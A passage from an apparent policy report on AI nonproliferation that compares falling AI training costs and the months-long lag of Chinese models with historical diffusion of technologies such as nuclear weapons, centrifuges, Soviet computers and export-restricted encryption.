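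All of these figures describe the cost of getting answers from an already trained model. That cost falls fastest when a developer releases a small model that performs as well as an older large one, and the customer doesn't have to pay for the training in advance. The figures therefore fit an actor who can buy access or download the newest weights. They overstate the decline for an actor who has to build the model, and for a thief with a single stolen file, who benefits from cheaper computing but not from later, better models. In Roodman and Bye's example, the cheap model belongs to OpenAI, which can refuse to serve a customer.

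Estimates for training costs are older and show a slower decline. Scharre's rates imply that costs fall 3.7-fold a year. The cost of the ImageNet program fell at almost the same rate, and Mosaic's figure for GPT-3 implies 3.2-fold a year. Scharre's margin of error for algorithms is wide, with a doubling time of 5.3 to 13 months. Over that range, falling costs would cancel out a tenfold increase in the cost of training in 15 to 28 months. The newer 13-fold figure measures something else, so it doesn't justify shortening that to 11 months. Still, an estimate from early 2024 is a weak basis for policy in late 2026, especially now that AI does a growing share of the research that produces better algorithms.

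The formula also leaves out growth in the actor's budget. If the budget grows by a factor of s each year, the delay shrinks to ln m / ln(gs). A tenfold penalty on training then delays a developer that doubles its spending every year by about 14 months instead of 21.

A ban on new chips works a little differently because it gets tighter with time. The buyer must keep using old chips while everyone else's improve, so its costs fall only through better algorithms, by 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. At Scharre's rates, this makes every wait a third longer. An actor that would have needed three years to afford a capability needs four, and one that would have needed six needs eight. A chip ban therefore adds the most delay for actors that started furthest from the capability.

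Regulators could also limit the compute used in a training run, whatever the run costs. Cheaper chips don't weaken such a limit, but better algorithms do. Scharre estimates that after about five years, a developer could match a frontier model of the late 2020s with a hundredth of its compute.

### A forecast from 2024 and what happened

Scharre used these rates to project how AI capabilities would spread with and without controls on hardware. Without controls, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would fall roughly 1,000-fold in five years (about 740-fold at the central rates). In one projection, a model trained on 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Biden administration required developers to report to the government, would cost about $155 million in 2024. Matching it would cost around $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028.

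For the case with controls, Scharre imagined a developer limited to chips no better than those of 2020 by export rules that nobody evaded. In 2024 it would pay about $1 billion for a training run that cost its rivals $280 million. By 2027 it would pay ten times as much as they did. Scharre concluded that the developer would soon be unable to afford to keep pace, but could still match once-frontier models two to three years late. Algorithms need that long to improve enough to offset the hardware penalty. For a tenfold penalty, the formula gives ln 10 / ln 2.7, or 2.3 years.

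Some of the dollar figures don't fit the stated rates. In Scharre's scenario, better algorithms alone cut this developer's cost of matching a 2028 frontier model from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032, a 200-fold drop. But doubling efficiency every 8.4 months gives only about a 52-fold drop in four years, so the model would still cost $2.3 billion. Chips and algorithms together would achieve about a 200-fold drop, but the scenario assumes this developer can't get the chips.

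The forecast was right about who would lead, but it greatly overestimated how far behind Chinese developers would be. It predicted a lag of two or three years, and the average has been seven months.

One reason is that Scharre's scenario was never meant to describe the real chip rules, which had gaps from the start. Another is that the two-to-three-year figure is for a follower that waits until it can match a model for the price the leader originally paid. A follower willing to spend what the leader spends now would match the model sooner. With frontier budgets growing 2.3-fold a year, a tenfold hardware penalty would put that follower about 13 months behind.

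That still isn't seven months, and Chinese developers have had far less to spend than their American rivals, which should have made the lag longer. They may have learned a lot from the leaders' models and methods, or been better at finding their own improvements than the projection allowed for. Scharre expected capabilities to spread more slowly if the leading companies withheld their methods. The companies did become more secretive, but either too much got out anyway or the followers needed less help than people thought, and we can't tell which from the lag alone.

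The forecast differs most from what happens in practice for people who will never train a large model. At Scharre's rates, a hobbyist with $10,000 to spend on training would have to wait until 2031 to match that $155 million model from 2024. Judging by Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, an equally good model that runs on a consumer graphics card is available within a year. The hobbyist can download one because another developer paid to train it and published the weights. Making training more expensive delays the hobbyist only if it slows down that developer.

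## How long countries took to adopt earlier technologies

Over the past two centuries, a new technology typically took decades to reach the average country. That wait has become much shorter, but poorer countries still use most technologies far less than richer ones do. Economists know this mainly from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, or CHAT, and studies that use it. CHAT might be a reasonable starting point for a government estimating how fast AI will spread, but it is a much better guide to how countries adopt AI than to how they learn to build it.

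### What the dataset records

*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) gives yearly figures on 104 technologies in 161 countries, from the early nineteenth century to 2003. Some series measure equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships, while others measure output, such as tons of steel from one type of furnace, or users, such as households with cable television. Forty-four of the technologies are medical, most of the rest come from farming, finance, steel, telecommunications, textiles and transport, and none of the categories is military.

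The simplest way to compare countries with these data is the usage lag, which Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe in *Technology Diffusion*. It is the number of years since the United States last used a technology as much as another country does now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The lag between AI models is calculated the same way, but with a capability score instead of electricity or computers per person. Because the usage lag depends on quantity, a country with a few very modern power stations can still be decades behind.

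### Working out when a technology arrived

The adoption lag takes more work, because CHAT rarely contains the date of a country's first steamship or telephone. Economists infer the date from the way use grew afterwards. On a chart of the logarithm of use against time, the curve is steep soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. Different countries' curves look like copies of one curve, shifted to the right where the technology came later and downwards where people use it less. Comin and Mestieri write this, in its simplest form, as

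y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of use, t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller b₁ moves it down. The full version also adjusts for national income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

The term in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived. Its logarithm changes as much between years one and two as between years 20 and 40, so a curve that is still bending sharply is a sign of recent arrival. The 2008 draft of a study by Comin and Hobijn uses this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The American curve was already fairly flat when the data began, which implies adoption in 1813. By this method, even the leading country adopted the technology with a lag, 25 years after the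 first American steamboat patent.

The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but they discarded almost a third of the estimates for placing adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. They kept estimates that were early by ten years or less, to allow for error. Later studies allow similar margins, so their tables include some negative lags.

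### Faster arrival, unequal use

The published version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 45 years. According to the draft, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology can't fully explain it.

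In the draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries accounted for 18%. Countries' relative positions also changed over time. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 more slowly than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted later inventions about as fast as other rich countries. A long lag in the past is therefore weak evidence that a determined government will be slow to adopt a new technology.

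*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measured how quickly countries' levels of use converged once a technology was spreading. It put the average rate at 4% a year, enough to halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

These results suggest a world that is steadily evening out, but Comin and Mestieri found that this was only half true. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimate both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and fastest outside the West. Intensity went the other way. Their fitted trends imply the following values for an invention near the start of the period and one near the end:

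| | Invention of 1820 | Invention of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

The average gap in technologies' arrival times between Western and other countries fell from 42 years to three, while other countries' intensity of use relative to Western countries fell by more than half. The estimates already allow for income, so lower incomes don't fully explain the lower intensity. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in arrival times and intensity together explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival contributed most to that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity contributed most in the twentieth.

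The reason intensity diverged is less certain. In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (2014), Comin conjectures that the most likely reason is knowledge. In his account, companies learn to use a new technology partly from using the previous one, so an early advantage grows over time. This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity, applied to countries.

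### Mobile networks and the newest estimates

CHAT's figures end in 2003, before smartphones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extend the analysis in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* to 31 technologies, including mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars. The average adoption lag is 41 years, and developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. Some of the individual estimates, with intensity converted to percentages, are:

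| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
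| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Fink and colleagues say adoption times fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't fit their own estimates, because the only post-2000 technologies in the study are 3G and 4G, at seven years and two years. It is closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, which is about 17 years.

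The long lags for solar power and electric cars come partly from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, long before anyone could buy a practical one. An adoption lag for AI would depend just as much on whether it was measured from an early research paper or from the release of ChatGPT.

Their most hopeful finding is that the old divergence in intensity has reversed for technologies invented after 1990. But that group includes only 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data for them count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people without a phone. Mobile phones and the internet, which CHAT measures by users, are at 43% and 44%. The network data show that poorer countries can install modern infrastructure quickly, but not that they use it as much as richer countries do.

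*Technology and Development* (Kenny and Yang, 2022) extends many of CHAT's series to 2020 and separates technologies that people consume, such as vaccines and telephones, from those that firms use in production. Use of consumption technologies converged strongly across countries. By 2020 the poorest fifth of countries had 64% as many mobile subscriptions per person as the richest fifth. Production technologies converged more slowly, and some not at all. Electricity consumption per person in the poorest fifth was 2.7% of the level in the richest fifth in 1970, and 2.5% in 2010. Steel use spread to more countries, while steel production became concentrated in fewer.

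Kenny and Yang distinguish creating technology from consuming it and from using it in production. AI fits this division quite well. Asking a chatbot for advice is consumption, running thousands of copies of a model in industry or research is production, and training a frontier model is creation. History gives good reason to expect consumption to spread quickly, but much less reason to expect production or creation to do so.

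### How fast people took up AI

Consumer use of generative AI spread faster than any technology in the CHAT dataset. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced over 70% of global ChatGPT traffic at launch, but only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month. This kind of access spread across countries within weeks because anyone with an internet connection could use a model running in an American data centre. The same arrangement lets the company running the model cut off a user or a country.

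Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people of working age used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised data on the use of its own software and adjusts for its market share and for internet access. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts the world figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) quotes the company's regional figures:

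| Period | World | Global North | Global South | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |

Microsoft describes the divide between North and South as widening. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the South's rate of use has barely changed relative to the North's. The level of use is also uncertain. Stanford's AI Index put adoption at 53% of the population, three times Microsoft's world figure, so the two must differ in whom they count or what they count as use.

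These figures also count only users, so we can't tell from them whether intensity of use is diverging again, as it did for most of the technologies in CHAT. If that pattern holds, countries will differ more in how much work AI does than in how many people use it.

The share of a country's working-age adults who use generative AI has little to do with whether the country builds the models. According to Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1%, the United Kingdom is at 42.2%, South Korea is at 37.1%, and the United States ranks 21st at 31.3%. The estimates are weakest in the places where nonproliferation policymakers most need them. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

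### What the record would have predicted for frontier AI

Imagine an official in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, who wanted to know how long other countries would take to follow. Treating generative AI as an invention of that year, the official could have got any of these answers from the historical studies:

| Method | Predicted adoption lag |
|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn's average | 45 years |
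| Fink and colleagues' trend across all technologies | 8 years |
| Fink and colleagues' trend across technologies invented after 1990 | 1.6 years |
| The internet's six years, less 4.3 years for each decade since 1983 | less than zero |

Chinese models have been about seven months behind the frontier on average. The closest sensible prediction, from a trend fitted to three kinds of mobile network, is almost three times as long. Fink and colleagues also fit separate trends for advanced and developing economies. Extended to 2022, these predict lags of ten years for advanced economies and eight for developing ones. This would mean that rich countries now get new technologies later than poor ones, which is implausible, so the trends have clearly been extended too far beyond the data.

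The historical rate of convergence is also a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities spread. At 4% a year, a follower would need 17 years to close half of its gap with the leader, and even at 12% it would need almost six. In Gan's model, borrowing alone would close half of the gap in six and a half months. Gan's rate is an assumption, but a rate anywhere near the historical one would be hard to reconcile with the lags that Epoch AI measures.

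Much of the error comes from comparing different sets of countries. The 45 years is an average over 166 countries, most of them far from the technological frontier, while the AI lag is for the second-fastest country in the world. The quickest adopters would be a fairer comparison. Fink and colleagues estimate that the fastest tenth of countries got the internet within about a year of its invention. Their equivalent estimate for 4G is minus one year. The method uses annual data and can put adoption before invention, so it is too coarse to predict a lag of some months.

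Adoption lags also include time that the lag between AI models leaves out. They are measured from a technology's invention, so they include the time the leader itself took to adopt it, which was 25 years for American steamships.

A more basic problem is that countries usually adopt a technology by buying it, not by learning to build it. CHAT counts a country's air traffic as soon as its own airlines fly, regardless of who built the aircraft, and few countries ever build their own. Comin and Mestieri note that most of the world's governments and companies do no significant research and development and rely on technology that already exists elsewhere. The historical lags are therefore a poor guide to how long a country takes to build frontier AI. They are far too long for China and far too short for the average country, which may never build it.

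The sample also excludes technologies that only a few countries ever obtained, because Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries. They had to assume that their 25 technologies were typical of everything invented in the period. That may be reasonable in a study of economic growth, but the excluded technologies are the ones that matter most for nonproliferation. If some technologies never spread beyond the countries that invented them, the true average lag is longer than 45 years.

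Few of the technologies in CHAT were under export control. Their makers mostly wanted foreign customers, and the buyers' governments usually wanted the goods. The dataset therefore provides some evidence of how fast a useful product spreads when nobody tries to stop it, but almost none of how much export controls would slow it down. Cases in which rivals copied something its owner was trying to withhold are better evidence of that.

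The distinction between when a technology arrives and how heavily it is used is more useful. Over time, new technologies reached poorer countries sooner, but heavy use still depended on equipment, power and trained workers. AI at scale needs all of these, so capable models could quite plausibly be available almost everywhere while a few countries do most of the computing. That would fit RAND's argument about the total number of chips. It is less clear whether export controls can keep China among the countries with low use. The gap in CHAT is mainly between rich and poor countries, and nobody imposed it. China also doesn't fit easily in the low-use group, since Kenny and Yang's figures for steel suggest that much of the world's production has moved there.

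## How long rivals took to copy restricted technologies

Most companies want to sell a new product as widely as possible while keeping competitors from making it, so industry has many examples of copying against the owner's wishes. Economists can ask the firms how long copying took and what it cost. Weapons and export controls provide fewer examples and worse data, but they are closer to what a government would attempt with AI.

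### How quickly firms copy each other

Firms find it hard to keep secrets from their rivals for long. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. Conversation between engineers is one likely way this information spreads. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, points out that engineers often can't find specialised know-how in any publication, and that engineers at competing firms are the most likely to have it.

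Rivals take longer to build on what they learn. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace ideas and found that science typically took 3.3 years to pass between firms, while technology took 4.8 years.

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured the cost of imitation in 1981. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, calls this the first empirical study of the subject. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the cost and time imitation would require. On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

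The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half, it was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's cost. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of these cases, the innovator was ahead in the field because long experience had given it know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

Patents were a weak barrier to imitation. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms thought that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs. They believed that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

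Imitation time in this study runs from the start of the imitator's own research, so it differs from the lag between the two launches. If an innovator takes four years from first research to launch, an imitator that needs 70% of that time takes 2.8 years. An imitator that hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once will launch at about the same time as the innovator. If it waits until a year after the innovator's launch, when it knows in detail how the product works, it will finish 3.8 years behind. The imitator's start date can therefore affect the lag more than its copying speed does.

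Over the twentieth century, competitors also began to enter markets much sooner. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) examined 46 major product innovations. The time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by the growth of markets. Their measure covers only the time until competitors enter, so it doesn't show how long competitors took to match the original product's quality.

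### Why complex weapons take longer

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy, despite globalisation and computer espionage. They compare two rising powers that each tried to match the best weapon of the day.

In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had known about the new design since 1903 but ignored it. Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1911 its firms were making modern turbines without foreign help, and 6-inch armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as 8-inch British plate. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3% of German shells.

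China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went less well, despite far more help. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, with older and weaker engines than its designers had planned and features that made it easier to detect.

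Gilli and Gilli attribute the difficulty of copying to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and a variation of a tenth of a millimetre can affect how well the parts of an engine work together. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is tacit, and over 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of that knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States wanted to reproduce a warhead material from the 1980s, almost all the staff who knew the process had left, and the work took ten years and cost over $90 million.

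Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady (2019) that some production techniques take long experience to master, however much a state wants them. He was answering the most common objection to his research, which is that a sufficiently determined state will manage to copy a technology.

Their evidence is stronger on time than on cost. They put China's cost saving at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. The upper figure is close to the 35% that imitators saved on average in Mansfield's sample, though an aircraft's price is a poor measure of its development cost. China saved almost no time, since each project took about twenty years. But its engineers started from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, so they had to advance further in that time than the Americans did.

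Two cases also can't establish a trend, and the evidence on the J-20 stops in early 2019. China has since fitted the aircraft with better domestic engines and built it in large numbers. It has had less success with civilian engines. Girishankar and colleagues (2026) write that in 2025 China made progress in AI despite limits on its chips, yet still could not produce a certified jet engine. The speed of copying evidently varies by technology, even within one country.

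A state can also have a weapon without being able to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational change they require. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Horowitz expects organisational change to be easier for armed forces that spend more on experiments, define their job broadly and are young enough not to have settled into a routine. Montgomery uses these conditions to help explain why states can fail to make use of nuclear technology they receive.

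Aircraft carriers are expensive and organisationally demanding, and few navies operate them well. Suicide bombing is cheap but still organisationally demanding, and long-established groups such as the Basque separatists of ETA didn't adopt it. Horowitz thought that specific technologies were not hard to copy, which Gilli and Gilli dispute. They continued the argument in *Correspondence* (2019). Both sides could be right about different technologies, since a suicide vest is much easier to copy than a jet engine.

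### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Seven other countries have tested one since:

| Country | First test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

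Israel secretly built a nuclear bomb in 1967 and has never acknowledged testing one. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

These intervals mostly reflect when each country began; building the bomb itself took less time. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it less than six years later. China decided in January 1955 and tested one just under ten years later. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb about a decade before it tested one. The Soviet Union was quickest, with the help of spies inside the American project. Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report.

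Later forecasts made the opposite mistake and overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. His warning drew on a secret study naming eight states that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Two of the eight had them by then, two more got them later, and the other four never did. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten other countries with the potential and incentives to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so.

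Robichaud argues that the forecasters mistook a political question for a technical one. They assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so, but most of those countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. About two dozen countries still keep some of the necessary capability in reserve. Montgomery similarly finds that a lack of clear motivation was an important reason Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany never went beyond exploring the idea of building the bomb.

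The superpowers tried to change the incentives behind that choice. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. States that pressed on risked sanctions or air strikes, which Israel carried out against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first, and several states with active weapons programmes refused to join. Exporting countries didn't agree on a list of sensitive equipment until 1974, after most of the countries in the table had tested.

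Controls on materials still mattered. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, physical goods that for years only a few countries could produce. Exporters made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build by denying other countries the equipment to produce them. But Robichaud thinks a careful cheater with enough patience would probably succeed, so supply controls alone can't explain why there are only nine nuclear-armed states.

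### Gas centrifuges

Centrifuges allow a clearer test because they made bomb material much easier to produce. A bomb needs the lighter isotope of uranium, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter one. Engineers pass the gas through many centrifuges until the uranium is rich enough.

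*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Kemp contrasts a plant using such centrifuges with the American plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older process called gaseous diffusion (passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025). Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make material for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

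Kemp's evidence is a history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now arguably match. Kemp found that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The technology needed for a bomb had stayed the same while the abilities of ordinary states kept growing. According to MIT News, Kemp concluded that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes of the past.

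Centrifuge know-how once depended on a few people. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe how Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, was released in 1956. American intelligence agents found him, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. That led to new generations of centrifuges in the United States and Europe. One engineer could carry the essentials of a centrifuge between countries, which Gilli and Gilli say nobody can do for a modern fighter jet.

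But copying a stolen, complicated centrifuge design could take three times as long as developing a simple one at home, as Montgomery's account of Pakistan showed. Because A.Q. Khan's customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. Montgomery considers Khan's network a net gain for nonproliferation because it slowed and exposed its customers.

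This is compatible with Kemp's argument, because Khan's customers were buying a machine that is hard to build, while Kemp is concerned with simple machines built at home. Governments can still use export controls to detect a rival that buys abroad, but the controls are of little use against one that builds everything itself, and centrifuge plants are small enough to be very hard to find.

Nuclear weapons became easier to build in the 1970s and 1980s, but the number of new nuclear states did not surge. This is the best evidence that most countries went without the bomb mainly by choice, not because they were unable to build it. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus on states' motives.

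### CoCom and Soviet computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to deny the Soviet bloc a much wider range of technology. From 1949 to 1994 they did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of restricted goods such as computers and precision machine tools. Most members belonged to NATO, and Japan joined in 1952. The Soviet Union wanted these goods, so if it went without any of them, it was because it couldn't obtain or make them.

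Soviet engineers designed some good early computers, but in the late 1960s the government decided to base a new family of machines on IBM's System/360, partly to use the large amount of software already written for it. IBM had announced System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet-bloc versions appeared seven or eight years later. By then IBM had released its successor. The Soviet Union never caught up, and the gap was at least as serious in the 1980s, when personal computers became common in the West but remained scarce in Soviet offices and homes.

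IBM's manuals described what the machines did, so a lack of information was not the main obstacle. Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce reliable chips and disk drives, and their managers had more reason to meet production targets than to improve quality. CoCom's controls probably contributed to the delay, since Soviet agencies went to great trouble to obtain restricted equipment, but it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from the Soviet economy.

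The Soviet effort to copy quiet American submarine propellers is better documented. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, told the Soviet Union how the United States made them. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet Union couldn't use the information because making the propellers took computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any it could build. CoCom restricted exports of those machines, but in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg used false export papers to supply the Soviet Union with milling machines and the computers to control them. American officials blamed the sale for a new generation of quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

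Secrecy had failed, but the control on physical goods worked until two companies in allied countries broke it. The control was possible because only a few firms could make such machines, but it required every one of those firms and its government to cooperate. Ordinary computers became much harder to control in the 1980s, when manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which were outside CoCom, sold personal computers around the world. In 1990, CoCom members relaxed many of their restrictions on computers.

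### American encryption rules

The United States had much less success with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The 128-bit keys in versions sold in the United States had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995, a researcher in France broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days by using idle computers to try keys.

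The US government was trying to restrict encryption software, but researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s, and any competent programmer could turn them into a program. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's code as a book, which was legal to export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

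In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. They had caused almost no delay for anyone determined to have strong encryption, including criminals and foreign governments, who could easily get around them. They mainly affected people who used whatever came with their browser, and many foreigners had weak protection for years as a result. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

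### Where AI chips and weights fit

The table places AI beside the restricted technologies. The times are for the fastest or best-documented follower.

| Technology | Physical or informational | Suppliers | Time to follow | Main restraint on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth fighters | Both | One country | 12 years, for a weaker aircraft | Inability |
| Nuclear weapons | Physical material; designs leaked | One country, later several | 4 years | Choice, for most capable states |
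| Simple centrifuges | Mostly informational | Most states could make their own | About 2 years | Choice |
| Mainframe computers (CoCom) | Physical | A few allied countries | 7 to 8 years | Inability |
| Precision milling machines (CoCom) | Physical | A few firms | Until two firms broke the rules | Inability |
| Strong encryption | Informational | Any competent programmer | Almost none | Little, for determined users |
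| AI chips | Physical | Very few firms | Unknown | Inability |
| Secret AI weights | Informational | A few companies | Months to train an equal; none after a theft | Secrecy and the cost of training |
| Published AI weights | Informational | Anyone with a copy | A download | Hardware to run them |

AI chips most resemble the milling machines that CoCom restricted. They are physical goods that few firms can make, and the country denied them can't yet produce equivalents in quantity. A few milling machines could equip a shipyard, but a frontier developer needs many thousands of chips, so an occasional smuggled crate does less damage and won't let a rival catch up. However, a suspicious order for chips is harder to spot than one for a machine that cuts submarine propellers, because businesses everywhere buy AI chips for ordinary purposes.

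Sastry and colleagues' comparison of compute to uranium is limited because most countries that could have built a bomb decided they were better off without one. AI is useful for almost everything a government or company does, and China is plainly trying to reach the frontier. Chip controls therefore have to work against a rival that is actively seeking the technology, as CoCom's had to.

Published weights are much like PGP, because nobody can recall them. Secret weights are harder to reproduce, because a single programmer can write an encryption program but can't train a frontier model. Theft would remove most of that difficulty, since a weights file is a finished product, whereas stolen plans for the F-22 left China with years of engineering still to do. Espionage is therefore worth more in AI than in the cases Gilli and Gilli studied.

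Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, while the J-20 was 12 years behind the F-22. The gap is shorter even though training an equally good model from scratch, like copying a fighter, takes a large team with a lot of unwritten knowledge. Part of the reason is probably that mistakes set AI developers back less. They can try out many changes on small models within days, and a model with some flaws is still useful, whereas a small flaw in a jet engine can destroy it. Like the firms in Mansfield's studies, AI developers also sell to the public and compete for the same engineers. A lag of some months would not have been unusual for one of those firms if it had started work before its rival's product came out.

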